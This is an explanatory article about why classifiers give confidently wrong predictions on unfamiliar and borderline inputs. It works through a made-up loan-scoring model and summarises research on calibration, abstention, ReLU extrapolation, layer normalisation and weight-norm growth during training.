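# Why classifiers are confidently wrong on unfamiliar and borderline cases, and what calibration and abstention can do about it

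## What does a classifier's confidence mean, and what makes a case unfamiliar or borderline?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, or classes. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and not-spam, and a credit-scoring model sorts loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters. Developers usually collect examples already labeled with the correct class and use a learning algorithm to fit a sorting rule to them. The training distribution is the population of labeled inputs from which these examples are drawn.

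Most classifiers return a probability for each class along with the label. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence, and people use it to judge how far to rely on the label. A hospital might act on a scan labelled at 99 percent and send one labelled at 60 percent to a radiologist. This works only if confidence drops when the label is doubtful, and often it does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two test photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83 percent and the other as "stone wall" at 88 percent. Confidence is especially likely to mislead on inputs unlike anything in the training data and on inputs that fall between classes. These two kinds of input need different remedies because of how a classifier computes its confidence.

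### From features to a probability

A classifier works on numbers, so developers first describe each input with a list of numbers called features. For a film review, these might be counts of positive and negative words. Because features come in different units, developers often standardise them by subtracting each feature's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 0 then means average, and 1 means one standard deviation above average.

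Logistic regression is among the simplest classifiers that output probabilities, and a neural network amounts to many logistic regressions stacked on one another, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the intercept. The total is the logit, written z. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

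σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Each further unit of logit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

An invented loan model uses two standardised features, income and existing debt. It computes z = income − 0.5 × debt, and σ(z) is the model's probability that the applicant will repay. Everyone in its training data was within three standard deviations of the average on both features. Three people now apply for loans.

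| Applicant | Income, debt | Logit | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Borderline | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Novel | (8, 2) | 7 | 0.999 |

The novel applicant gets the highest probability of the three, even though nobody like them was in the data. That probability might be right, since people with enormous incomes may well repay their loans, or it might be the result of a clerk typing an extra zero in the income. The lender has no comparable loans with which to distinguish the two cases.

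With more than two classes, the classifier computes one logit per class and passes them all through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

softmax(z_i) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Jurafsky and Martin apply softmax to six logits, 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. The class with logit 3.2 gets a probability of 0.74, and the runner-up, with logit 1.2, gets only 0.10. (With two classes whose logits are z and 0, softmax gives the same result as the sigmoid.) The probabilities of the listed classes add up to 1 for any input, so a softmax classifier whose only classes are cat and dog divides all the probability between them even when the image shows neither.

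Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average cross-entropy loss over the training examples. The loss on each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For the ordinary applicant, it is 0.31 if they repay and 1.31 if they default. A prediction of 0.999 has a loss near zero when it is right and about 7 when it is wrong. Training therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but only on the training examples. The training set has no applicant at (8, 2), so the model could be badly wrong there without raising the average loss.

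### From a probability to a decision

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top-ranked class changes. In the loan model, it is the line where income equals half of debt, and the borderline applicant falls exactly on it.

Choosing a decision threshold is a separate task from estimating a probability, and it falls to whoever acts on that probability. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the documentation of the programming library scikit-learn, compares the two tasks to deciding whether to take an umbrella and estimating the chance of rain. The library's default threshold is 0.5, so the decision changes exactly at the boundary, but the consequences of errors can justify a different threshold. Doctors who screen for tumours may want to follow up at a much lower probability, since a missed cancer does far more harm than an extra test. A lender might need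 a higher threshold. If a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable on average only when the probability of repayment is above 0.8. At that threshold, the lender turns down the ordinary applicant, whose 0.73 is backed by plenty of evidence, and approves the novel one, whose higher probability is backed by none.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 73 percent of the labels it gives at 0.73 confidence are correct. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the share of its labels that are correct. It abstains when it gives no label, usually so that a person or another procedure can decide.

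Calibration describes groups of cases. The loan model could be calibrated over 100,000 ordinary applicants and still produce a worthless confidence score at (8, 2), because a single case barely changes the average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient cares about how reliable a test result is in her own case, which average reliability does not determine.

### Near the boundary, or far from the data

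Researchers distinguish two reasons for a classifier to abstain. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, call them ambiguity, when an input lies close to the decision boundary, and novelty, when it lies far from the training data. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, link ambiguity to overlapping classes and mislabelled examples, and novelty to rare inputs or a change in the population.

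A borderline case is an input that lies near the model's decision boundary or whose correct label informed people dispute, as moderators might dispute whether a joke counts as harassment. An input with one of these properties usually has the other, but not always, because the model may have put its boundary in the wrong place. A novel input is one from outside the training distribution, called out-of-distribution (OOD) in the literature. "Marginal case" covers both borderline and novel inputs.

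A case can be near the boundary or far from it and, independently, near the data or far from it, which gives four combinations. The loan model's three applicants cover three of them, and an applicant at (4, 8), with high income and very high debt, covers the fourth.

| | Region dense with training data | Region empty of training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the boundary** | Borderline applicant (0.5, 1): confidence 0.50 | Applicant at (4, 8): confidence 0.50 |
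| **Far from the boundary** | Ordinary applicant (1, 0): confidence 0.73 | Novel applicant (8, 2): confidence 0.999 |

Confidence measures only the distance from the boundary, and in the loan model this is exact. An input's distance d from the boundary is the size of its logit divided by √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, so the confidence is σ(1.12 × d). The ordinary applicant is 0.9 units from the boundary and the novel applicant is 6.3. The formula doesn't account for how many training examples lie nearby. Inputs with equal confidence form lines parallel to the boundary, and those lines extend indefinitely beyond the training data. An applicant at (4, 6) gets the same 0.73 confidence as the ordinary applicant at (1, 0), although only the ordinary applicant resembles anyone who has received a loan.

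Large neural networks behave similarly. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) derives bounds for a vision transformer, a common type of image network. Any input at least 5.07 units from the boundaries, measured in the network's feature space, gets a confidence of at least 90 percent, and any input within 0.42 units gets at most 60 percent. The bounds hold both inside and outside the region that the training data span, so only closeness to a boundary can explain low confidence. High confidence also gives little information about how far an input is from the boundary. According to *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), logits typically grow with distance from the boundary, while softmax probabilities quickly level off. In the loan model, doubling the logit from 7 to 14 raises the confidence only from 0.9991 to 0.9999992.

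*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) raises a real objection to reasoning from two-feature examples, arguing that confidence fails in them because they are so simple. With two features, the obvious way to make an unusual input is to magnify an ordinary one, and (8, 2) is the ordinary applicant (1, 0.25) multiplied by eight. A deep network computes its own features in its last layer, and an unfamiliar image may produce weak features or an odd combination of them. The image then lands near a boundary and gets low confidence. This is compatible with the bounds for the vision transformer, because novelty lowers confidence only by putting the image near a boundary. How often this happens is an empirical question that can't be settled with the loan model.

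### How inputs become unfamiliar

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), between training and use, while the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs. The correct label for the drawings is still "dog", and the classifier may predict it.

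New-class shift, also called semantic shift, occurs when inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. If a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given a photo of a fox, every label it can give is wrong, however confident it is. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that a model should not make a prediction on such inputs.

Researchers disagree about which of these count as out-of-distribution. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting novel images, reserves the term for new classes and treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, because the classifier ought to be able to label them. Valdenegro-Toro's definition is wider and includes dog breeds missing from the training set. In the loan example, the novel applicant will either repay or default, and both are trained classes, so a detector built on the narrow definition would not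 be meant to flag this person. The wider definition is safer for a lender, who needs a warning whenever the data don't support a prediction.

Novelty also comes in degrees. *COOkeD* describes near novelty as new classes in familiar-looking images, and far novelty as new classes whose images also look different. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox is a near novelty and a house is a far one. Researchers who train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, use CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things, to test near novelty and handwritten digits to test far novelty. Valdenegro-Toro calls far novelties very easy to detect. A lender who compared each applicant with past applicants would spot an income of 8 at once, but one who looked only at the model's confidence would find this applicant the least suspicious of the three.

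### Two kinds of doubt

Label uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, is doubt about the correct class that would remain even with more training data. The standard example is a coin toss. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt, caused by limited data, about which model is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate it by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure as they would be about a coin toss, but they could find the answer in a dictionary.

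A single probability does not distinguish borderline cases from unfamiliar ones. Suppose the lender has made hundreds of loans to people like the borderline applicant at (0.5, 1), and half of them repaid. The model's 0.50 then accurately reflects how such loans turn out. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that someone who knew p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about that input, even if the classes overlapped there. The applicant at (4, 8) also gets 0.50, but that figure is not based on any comparable loans.

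Borderline cases usually involve label uncertainty and novel cases usually involve model uncertainty, but there are exceptions. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a model can also make errors in regions with plenty of training data because it is too simple, for example when it draws a straight boundary and the true one is curved. More data will not fix these errors, but a more flexible model might.

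Whether uncertainty can be removed depends on what one is allowed to change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, if the lender also recorded how steady each applicant's income was, the people at (0.5, 1) who repay might differ visibly from those who default. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) therefore holds that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. Label uncertainty, as used here, assumes that the features are fixed and only the amount of data can grow.

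Even then, it matters where the new data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. Inputs take the value 0 or 1, and all training data sit at 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect at 0. A million more examples at 0 do not reduce the uncertainty about the label at 1, but a single example at 1 removes it. The case is extreme by design. A lender can avoid the problem by assuming that one straight-line rule holds at every income, but its predictions for incomes missing from its data then depend on that assumption.

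Young also shows that when examples from the training population fall in the empty region only rarely, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the share that fall there. If the share halves, the lender needs about twice as much data. If one applicant in 100,000 resembles the novel applicant, a lender with 10,000 past loans has about a nine in ten chance of having seen none. Ten thousand more ordinary loans would probably not include one either, but a few loans made deliberately to people with very high incomes would supply the missing evidence.

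## Why is a classifier confident far from its training data?

In the loan model, doubling an applicant's features doubles the logit. An intercept would shift every logit by a fixed amount, which matters less as the features grow. The ordinary applicant, at (1, 0), has a logit of 1 and a repayment probability of 0.73. Raising income to 2 gives a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88, and raising it to 4 gives a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.98. The lender's data end at three standard deviations, but the same formula applies beyond that point. Scaling the features leaves the model's confidence unchanged only for applicants exactly on the decision boundary, like the one at (4, 8).

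For a large family of neural networks, there is a proof that confidence does not level off where the training data stop, even though these networks, unlike a linear formula, can represent nonlinear functions.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU network alternates layers of weighted sums with layers of these units. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if all the features of almost any input x are multiplied by a number α, the network's confidence in a single class approaches 1 as α grows. The result covers networks with convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling, which included most image classifiers of that period.

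1. At any given input, each hidden unit is either on (it passes its value along) or off (it outputs 0). Once the pattern of on and off is fixed, the whole network collapses into one weighted sum per class. The logits are Vx + a, where V holds one row of weights for each class and a holds one constant for each class. A function of this form is called affine.
2. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so there are finitely many regions.
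3. Now travel outward from the origin through x. If the path left a region and later came back, convexity would put the stretch in between inside that region too, which is a contradiction. The path therefore visits each region at most once. Since there are finitely many, it must enter a last region and stay there forever.
4. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of weights. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls away from every other class at a constant rate as α increases. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, and when all the gaps grow without limit, the leading class's probability tends to 1.

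The theorem's only condition is that no region's V contains two identical rows. If two classes had the same weights in an outermost region, the gap between their scores would stop growing and confidence could stall at 0.5. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine normal training producing this unless the network's output were constant. The "almost" in "almost any input" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly, such as the loan model's boundary. A randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of these.

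Nothing in the proof says that the winning class is the right one, or even the one that was winning at the edge of the data. Suppose a lender trains a small ReLU network, and it turns out to be the loan model plus one hidden unit:

z = income − 0.5 × debt − 1.5 × max(0, income − 2.5)

The extra unit has no effect for anyone with an income below 2.5, and it lowers the logit by at most 0.75 for anyone in the training data. A model could learn this unit from a few defaults among the richest past borrowers. The table shows the outputs of both models at points farther and farther out along the line through the novel applicant, where debt is a quarter of income.

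| Income, debt | Loan model: probability of repayment | With the extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| (4, 1) | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| (8, 2) | 0.999 | 0.22 |
| (16, 4) | 0.9999992 | 0.002 |

The two models make the same prediction for nearly everyone in the training data, but at an income of 16, one predicts repayment and the other predicts default, both with near certainty. A few loans at the edge of the data determine the slope, and the network extends that slope indefinitely.

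The theorem covers scaling every feature at once, but the clerk who types an extra zero changes only one. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the argument to this case. If a single feature is pushed far enough, the input again enters one region and stays there. Provided that region's V has no zero entries, the predicted probabilities then settle at fixed values. Ulmer and Cinà were motivated by medical records, where earlier work had found that networks assigned high certainty to vast areas far from any patient in their training data.

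The distance that counts as "far enough" can be small. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) restates the theorem for classifiers that take a brain scan and a date. In its experiments, predictions reached their limiting distribution just a few years past the observed time points.

Most current transformers use smoother units than ReLU, such as GELU, and the proof doesn't automatically carry over to them. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to reproduce the curve x² between −3 and 3 and then examined their outputs outside that range. The outputs of 14 of the 15 GELU networks grew without bound in both directions. Each GELU unit flattens out on one side and grows on the other, but training had produced some units that grow to the left and others that grow to the right. The output of a network of sigmoid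 units levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These networks predict a number, but a classifier's logits are also numbers before softmax converts them to probabilities, so the result plausibly transfers to classifiers that use such units without any normalisation.

### Models whose confidence stops rising

High confidence far from the data isn't a law of classification. A radial-basis network compares an input with each training example and lets the influence of an example fade with distance:

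f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl × e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here x_l is a training example, α_kl is the weight it contributes to class k, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from every example, all the logits shrink toward 0, and softmax turns equal logits into equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues put a number on "far". Let K be the number of classes and let A be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. Every class probability is then within ε of 1/K as soon as the squared distance to the nearest training example reaches

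(1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

A radial-basis version of the loan model with γ = 0.5 and A = 1,000 gives a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 to every applicant more than 4.7 units from the nearest past applicant. The novel applicant at (8, 2) is at least 5 units away, since nobody in the data had an income above 3. This model gives that applicant 0.50, while the original gives 0.999. The borderline applicant also gets about 0.50, so a lender couldn't tell the two apart by confidence alone.

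A decision tree's confidence stays constant as inputs move far beyond the training data, instead of climbing as it does in the loan model. A tree splits the data at a series of thresholds, such as "income above 2", until each input falls into a final group called a leaf. In a classification tree, the leaf's confidence is usually the share of its training examples that belong to the majority class. Suppose the outermost leaf holds 50 past borrowers with incomes above 2, of whom 45 repaid. The tree then assigns a 0.90 probability of repayment to any applicant with an income above 2, whether it is 2.1, 8 or 8,000.

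Most of the literature on this concerns trees that predict quantities. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) notes that when a random forest, which averages many trees, extrapolates, its prediction stays close to the values of the nearest training samples. A forest therefore can never predict a value outside the range it has seen. This may have mattered in a case reported in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019), where a random forest forecasting Iowa corn yields from earlier years failed to beat ordinary linear regression. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) treats the same piecewise-constant behaviour as a basic limitation of trees in forecasting. It is a milder fault in a classifier, because probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1 anyway, but a classification tree still gives no sign that an applicant is far beyond the last threshold.

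### What ordinary networks did in 2018

The theorem describes what happens as α goes to infinity, but not how much scaling a real network needs to become highly confident. Hein and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers cropped from street photographs (SVHN), and two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They measured average confidence on each network's own test images and on smoothed noise. Then they took random noise images and searched for the smallest multiplier that raised confidence to 99.9 percent.

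| Trained on | Confidence on own test set | Confidence on smoothed noise | Median multiplier for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 |

The CIFAR-10 network also classified images of house numbers. None of its ten classes is a digit, so all its labels were wrong, yet its average confidence was 0.800. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images would also have accepted 78 percent of the house numbers. These networks are old and small by present standards, and the figures show how ordinary training behaved before researchers started to correct for this overconfidence.

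The theorem doesn't apply directly to inputs confined to a fixed range. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image multiplied by eight is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tested scaled noise after forcing it back into the valid range. On all four datasets, more than 98 percent of the resulting images still got over 95 percent confidence. This result was measured on one peculiar kind of image, and the proof doesn't guarantee it. Applicants' incomes have no such ceiling, so the theorem is more relevant to a lender than to a photo-sorting app.

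The usual method of recalibration, dividing all the logits by a constant, doesn't prevent the high confidence that the theorem predicts. An input just has to move farther to reach the same confidence. Refusing to classify low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because confidence is high in these cases. Training on noise labelled as "no class in particular" raised the multiplier needed for high confidence on three of the four datasets but could not eliminate the effect.

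### Evidence that networks fall back on a constant guess

Confidence on house numbers was too high, but lower than on the test set. One possible reason, raised earlier as an objection, is that an unfamiliar image may produce weak features. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general hypothesis and tested it on eight datasets.

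The paper uses the term "optimal constant solution" for the output that would minimise a network's average training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input. Under cross-entropy loss, this is the list of class frequencies in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it gives each class 0.10. The hypothesis is that a network's outputs drift toward this solution as inputs become less like the training data.

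To test this, Kang and colleagues measured how much new sets of inputs differed from the training inputs. For each new set, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training inputs and scored how well the classifier could pick out the new ones. A score of 0.5 means that the two sets look alike to the classifier, and a score of 1 means that it can separate them perfectly. The new sets included blurred and noisy photographs, sketches and artistic renderings of familiar objects, skin lesions photographed in other countries, and Amazon reviews by different customers. The networks tested included convolutional image models and a small language transformer. As the score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the constant guess, and this trend held across three loss functions.

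With one of the three loss functions, networks predicted a quantity together with a variance, and the predicted variance rose as inputs became stranger. The best constant guess for these networks has a large variance, so this result rules out the simpler explanation that strange inputs just shrink all of a network's outputs, which in a classifier happens to look like caution. The review dataset is weaker evidence because the researchers kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified, in order to sharpen the shift, and misclassified inputs tend to get lower confidence even when they are familiar.

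The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, each layer's weights in a trained network respond strongly to the few directions along which the training examples vary. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that line up less well with those directions, so the signal shrinks a little at each layer and is small by the last ones. The output then depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of input. Second, these constants, passed through the rest of the network, produce an output close to the best single guess for all inputs.

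Kang and colleagues checked both parts on networks trained on digits and small photographs. The signal in the late layers shrank as they rotated the digits further or added more noise. When they replaced the signal at a late layer with zero, the output was nearly the constant guess. They found the same pattern in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with and without the normalisation layers discussed below.

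In the loan setting, suppose borrowers repaid 80 percent of past loans. A network whose output didn't depend on its input would minimise its loss with a bias of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, since σ(1.39) = 0.80. If an unusual applicant's features contribute almost nothing to the final logit, the network outputs about 0.80, which is the past repayment rate and doesn't depend on the applicant.

The drift toward the constant guess isn't universal, and the paper documents two failures. Images altered to fool a digit classifier were stranger than the test images by the paper's measure, yet their outputs were further from the constant guess. Their features were larger than normal, probably because the alteration had pushed them in the directions the weights respond to. In the second failure, a model that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted as expected when the photos were blurred, but speckled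 noise moved its predictions away from the constant guess, toward older ages. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In both failures, an unfamiliar input contained a lot of whatever the network responds to. A lender has reason to worry about this, because a mistyped income can be an unfamiliar input with a very large value for the feature that the loan model weighs most.

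The strangeness score also has a flaw, which its inventors point out. If the new set consisted of all the training images of one kind, a classifier could easily distinguish it from the full training set, even though the network would handle those images well. The paper does not settle which kinds of shift produce the drift or how far it goes.

### How both results can be true

Both findings can hold for a single network because they concern different ways of moving away from the training data. Hein and colleagues keep the direction of the input fixed and increase its size without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly change the kind of input while its size stays within the normal range, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of bounded size.

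That analysis uses ReLU networks whose only bias is in the last layer. In such a network, multiplying the input by α also multiplies the signal s by α, so the logit is αs + b. For an unfamiliar applicant with a signal of only 0.05 and the same bias of 1.39, the logit at normal size is 1.44 and the probability of repayment is 0.81, close to the constant guess. At a hundred times the size, the logit is 6.39 and the probability is 0.998. If the signal were −0.05, the same scaling would make the network 97 percent confident of default. The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds in an unfamiliar direction, but the input has to be scaled up further before the network becomes confident.

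The number of features matters as well. The earlier objection to two-feature examples suggests that the loan model is a better guide to a credit file with a dozen columns than to a photograph, though no experiment here tests this directly.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results in similar terms. They say that outside its training data, a network either extends its last affine piece or falls back on an average of what it was trained on. They add that softmax outputs can't diverge, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. This bound doesn't prevent overconfidence, because in Hein's theorem the logits diverge while the probability converges to 1. Confidence therefore depends on whether anything keeps the logits small.

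The 2018 figures are consistent with this explanation. For the CIFAR-10 network, the constant guess would have a confidence of 0.10. House numbers lowered the network's confidence from 0.949 to 0.800, a small part of the way to 0.10.

### Normalisation and transformers

Layer normalisation, a step in nearly all transformers, limits the size of logits. It takes the list of numbers inside a layer, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, so they come out at a standard size however large they were before. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that every output of the step lies on the surface of a fixed ellipsoid.

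Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analyse how layer normalisation affects a network's output far from its training data. They study infinitely wide networks, for which the result of training has an exact formula. For any such network without layer normalisation, there are training sets that make the expected output grow without limit. With a single normalisation step anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded for every training set and every input. This guarantee depends on training by gradient descent, the standard procedure, because some other weight settings that fit the data equally well would still give arbitrarily large outputs.

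Their theory could also explain the drift that Kang and colleagues observed. Training sets are explosive when their inputs all point in broadly similar directions. With very many features, most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles, so such training sets hardly ever occur.

A model with bounded outputs can still be inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs. Ziomek and colleagues trained several models on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. On small proteins, all the models explained about 60 percent of the variation in the target. On large ones, networks with layer normalisation explained 50 percent and a plain network 31 percent. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, explained only 27 percent, even though trees can't produce runaway values.

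These results concern predicted quantities, and applying them to a classifier's confidence requires a further inference. If a normalisation step feeds directly into the final weighted sum, the logits are bounded for any input, so confidence can't reach 1 in the limit and Hein's conclusion fails. But the bound can be very high. In a transformer whose layers are 768 numbers wide, plain normalisation produces a vector of length √768, about 27.7. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by up to 27.7. A gap that large puts confidence within a trillionth of 1, so such a model could still be overconfident far from its training data.

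Transformers for tables of data, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are the case closest to a lender's. They take a whole labelled training set as part of their input and classify new rows by comparing them with it. The comparison uses attention, which averages the training rows, giving more weight to those that resemble the new one. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, argue that when a new row resembles none of the training rows, the weights become nearly equal. The average is then the same for every such row, so every sufficiently unusual applicant would get the same prediction.

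They present this as an idealisation, since the derivation assumes a single attention layer and an extreme shift, while the real models have many layers. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the weights are nearly equal. Attention usually measures resemblance by multiplying two lists of numbers together. If an extreme income produced a list of very large numbers, the products would spread further apart and the weights would become less equal. The argument is therefore more convincing for a row that differs in kind from the training data than for one that only has very large values.

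### When the constant guess is itself confident

Drifting toward the constant guess makes a network cautious when there are ten equally common classes, but it can make the network confident when one class dominates the training data. This second claim is an inference from the definition of the guess, and Kang and colleagues did not test it. The guess equals the class frequencies in the training data, so if 95 percent of the training labels are the same, a network that has drifted all the way has 95 percent confidence in that label. In the loan example, if 95 percent of past loans were repaid, an applicant about whom the network has extracted no information gets a repayment probability of 0.95, which is above the lender's threshold of 0.8.

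The accuracy of the constant guess then depends on the unfamiliar cases. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model that predicts high or low income from census records and is then applied to a group of women among whom high incomes were rarer. A constant guess of "low income" suits that group, so the model remains accurate. For a model that predicts forest types, the new data came from elevations where a few species dominate, and the constant guess was often wrong.

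Kang and colleagues use the drift toward a constant guess to make a network abstain. They add "abstain" as an option and train the network to predict the reward for each option: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining always gives 0, so it is the best constant choice, and a network that drifts toward its constant guess therefore moves toward abstaining.

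On four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers with the same abstain option almost never used it, because abstaining was never the correct answer in their training data. The two methods earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting networks earned more as the shift grew. Their rewards came fairly close to those of a benchmark that had the advantage of being tuned on the shifted images. The experiment is meant to show that the choice of loss determines a network's default behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and it isn't presented as evidence that this is the best method of abstaining.

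Unequal classes are a problem for this method too. A lender faces the same rewards if it earns 1 on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default, and gets 0 for declining to decide. If a share p of past loans was repaid, the constant guess for the reward from lending is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. At p = 0.7 the guess is −0.5, so a network that falls back on it sends unfamiliar applicants to a human. At p = 0.95 the guess is +0.75, so the network lends to all of them.

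## Why does a classifier sound sure about cases near its boundary?

Confidence rises with distance from the decision boundary, and the size of the weights determines how fast. In the loan model, the probability of repayment lies between 0.1 and 0.9 only when the logit is within 2.2 of zero, because ln(0.9/0.1) is about 2.2. The size of the logit grows by 1.12 for each unit of distance from the boundary. That rate is the weight norm ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This unsure zone therefore extends on each side of the boundary for a distance of

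2.2 / ‖w‖

In the loan model, the zone extends 1.97 units each way. Tripling both weights leaves the logit at zero for the same applicants, so the boundary doesn't move and nobody's label changes, but the zone shrinks to 0.66 units.

| | Original weights | Weights trebled |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the unsure zone | 1.97 | 0.66 |
| Borderline applicant (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary applicant (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.95 |
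| Applicant 1 unit from the boundary | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Novel applicant (8, 2) | 0.999 | 0.999999999 |

The lender has learned nothing new about any of these people, yet the predicted probability of repayment for the applicant one unit from the boundary has risen from 0.75 to 0.97. Both models give the same labels, so their accuracy is the same. But the lender's threshold for making a loan is 0.8, so its decisions change. An applicant had to be 1.24 units from the boundary to get a loan under the original weights, and now needs to be only 0.41 units away. If the original probabilities were calibrated, only 61 percent of applicants at 0.41 units repay, so the lender will lose money on them.

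*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) defines the thickness of a boundary as the distance between two chosen levels of confidence. It proves that a linear classifier's boundary thickness is inversely proportional to its weight norm.

### Why training enlarges the weights

Training data are linearly separable if some straight boundary puts every example on its correct side. Suppose the lender's data are separable and every past borrower is one unit from the boundary. The cross-entropy loss per borrower is then ln(1 + e^(−‖w‖)). This is 0.28 with the original weights, 0.034 with weights three times as large, and 0.00001 with weights ten times as large. Larger weights always lower the loss, but no finite weights bring it to zero.

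When the classes overlap, the weights don't grow without limit. If a quarter of the borrowers one unit inside the repaying side had defaulted, tripling the weights would raise the average loss on that group from 0.56 to 0.87. The loss on the group is lowest when the predicted probability of repayment is 0.75, which corresponds to a finite weight norm.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, work out how fast the weights grow when nothing stops them. After t steps of gradient descent on separable data, the weight vector is

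w(t) = ŵ × ln t + a remainder

For almost all datasets, the remainder stays bounded. The vector ŵ points in the direction whose boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. Once the first term dominates, the norm grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps t, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the norm and halves the width of the zone where the classifier is unsure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes late training on separable data as growth in the norm while the direction slowly settles.

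The theorem covers linear models and some restricted cases of deep networks. Soudry and colleagues also trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data and saw the same pattern.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer's weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
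| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The network made fewer mistakes on the validation images, which it hadn't trained on, but its loss on them more than doubled. At epoch 50, the average loss per mistake was at most 4.2, even if mistakes accounted for all of the loss. At epoch 4,000, it was about 13 if mistakes accounted for nearly all of the loss. A loss of 13 corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about two in a million.

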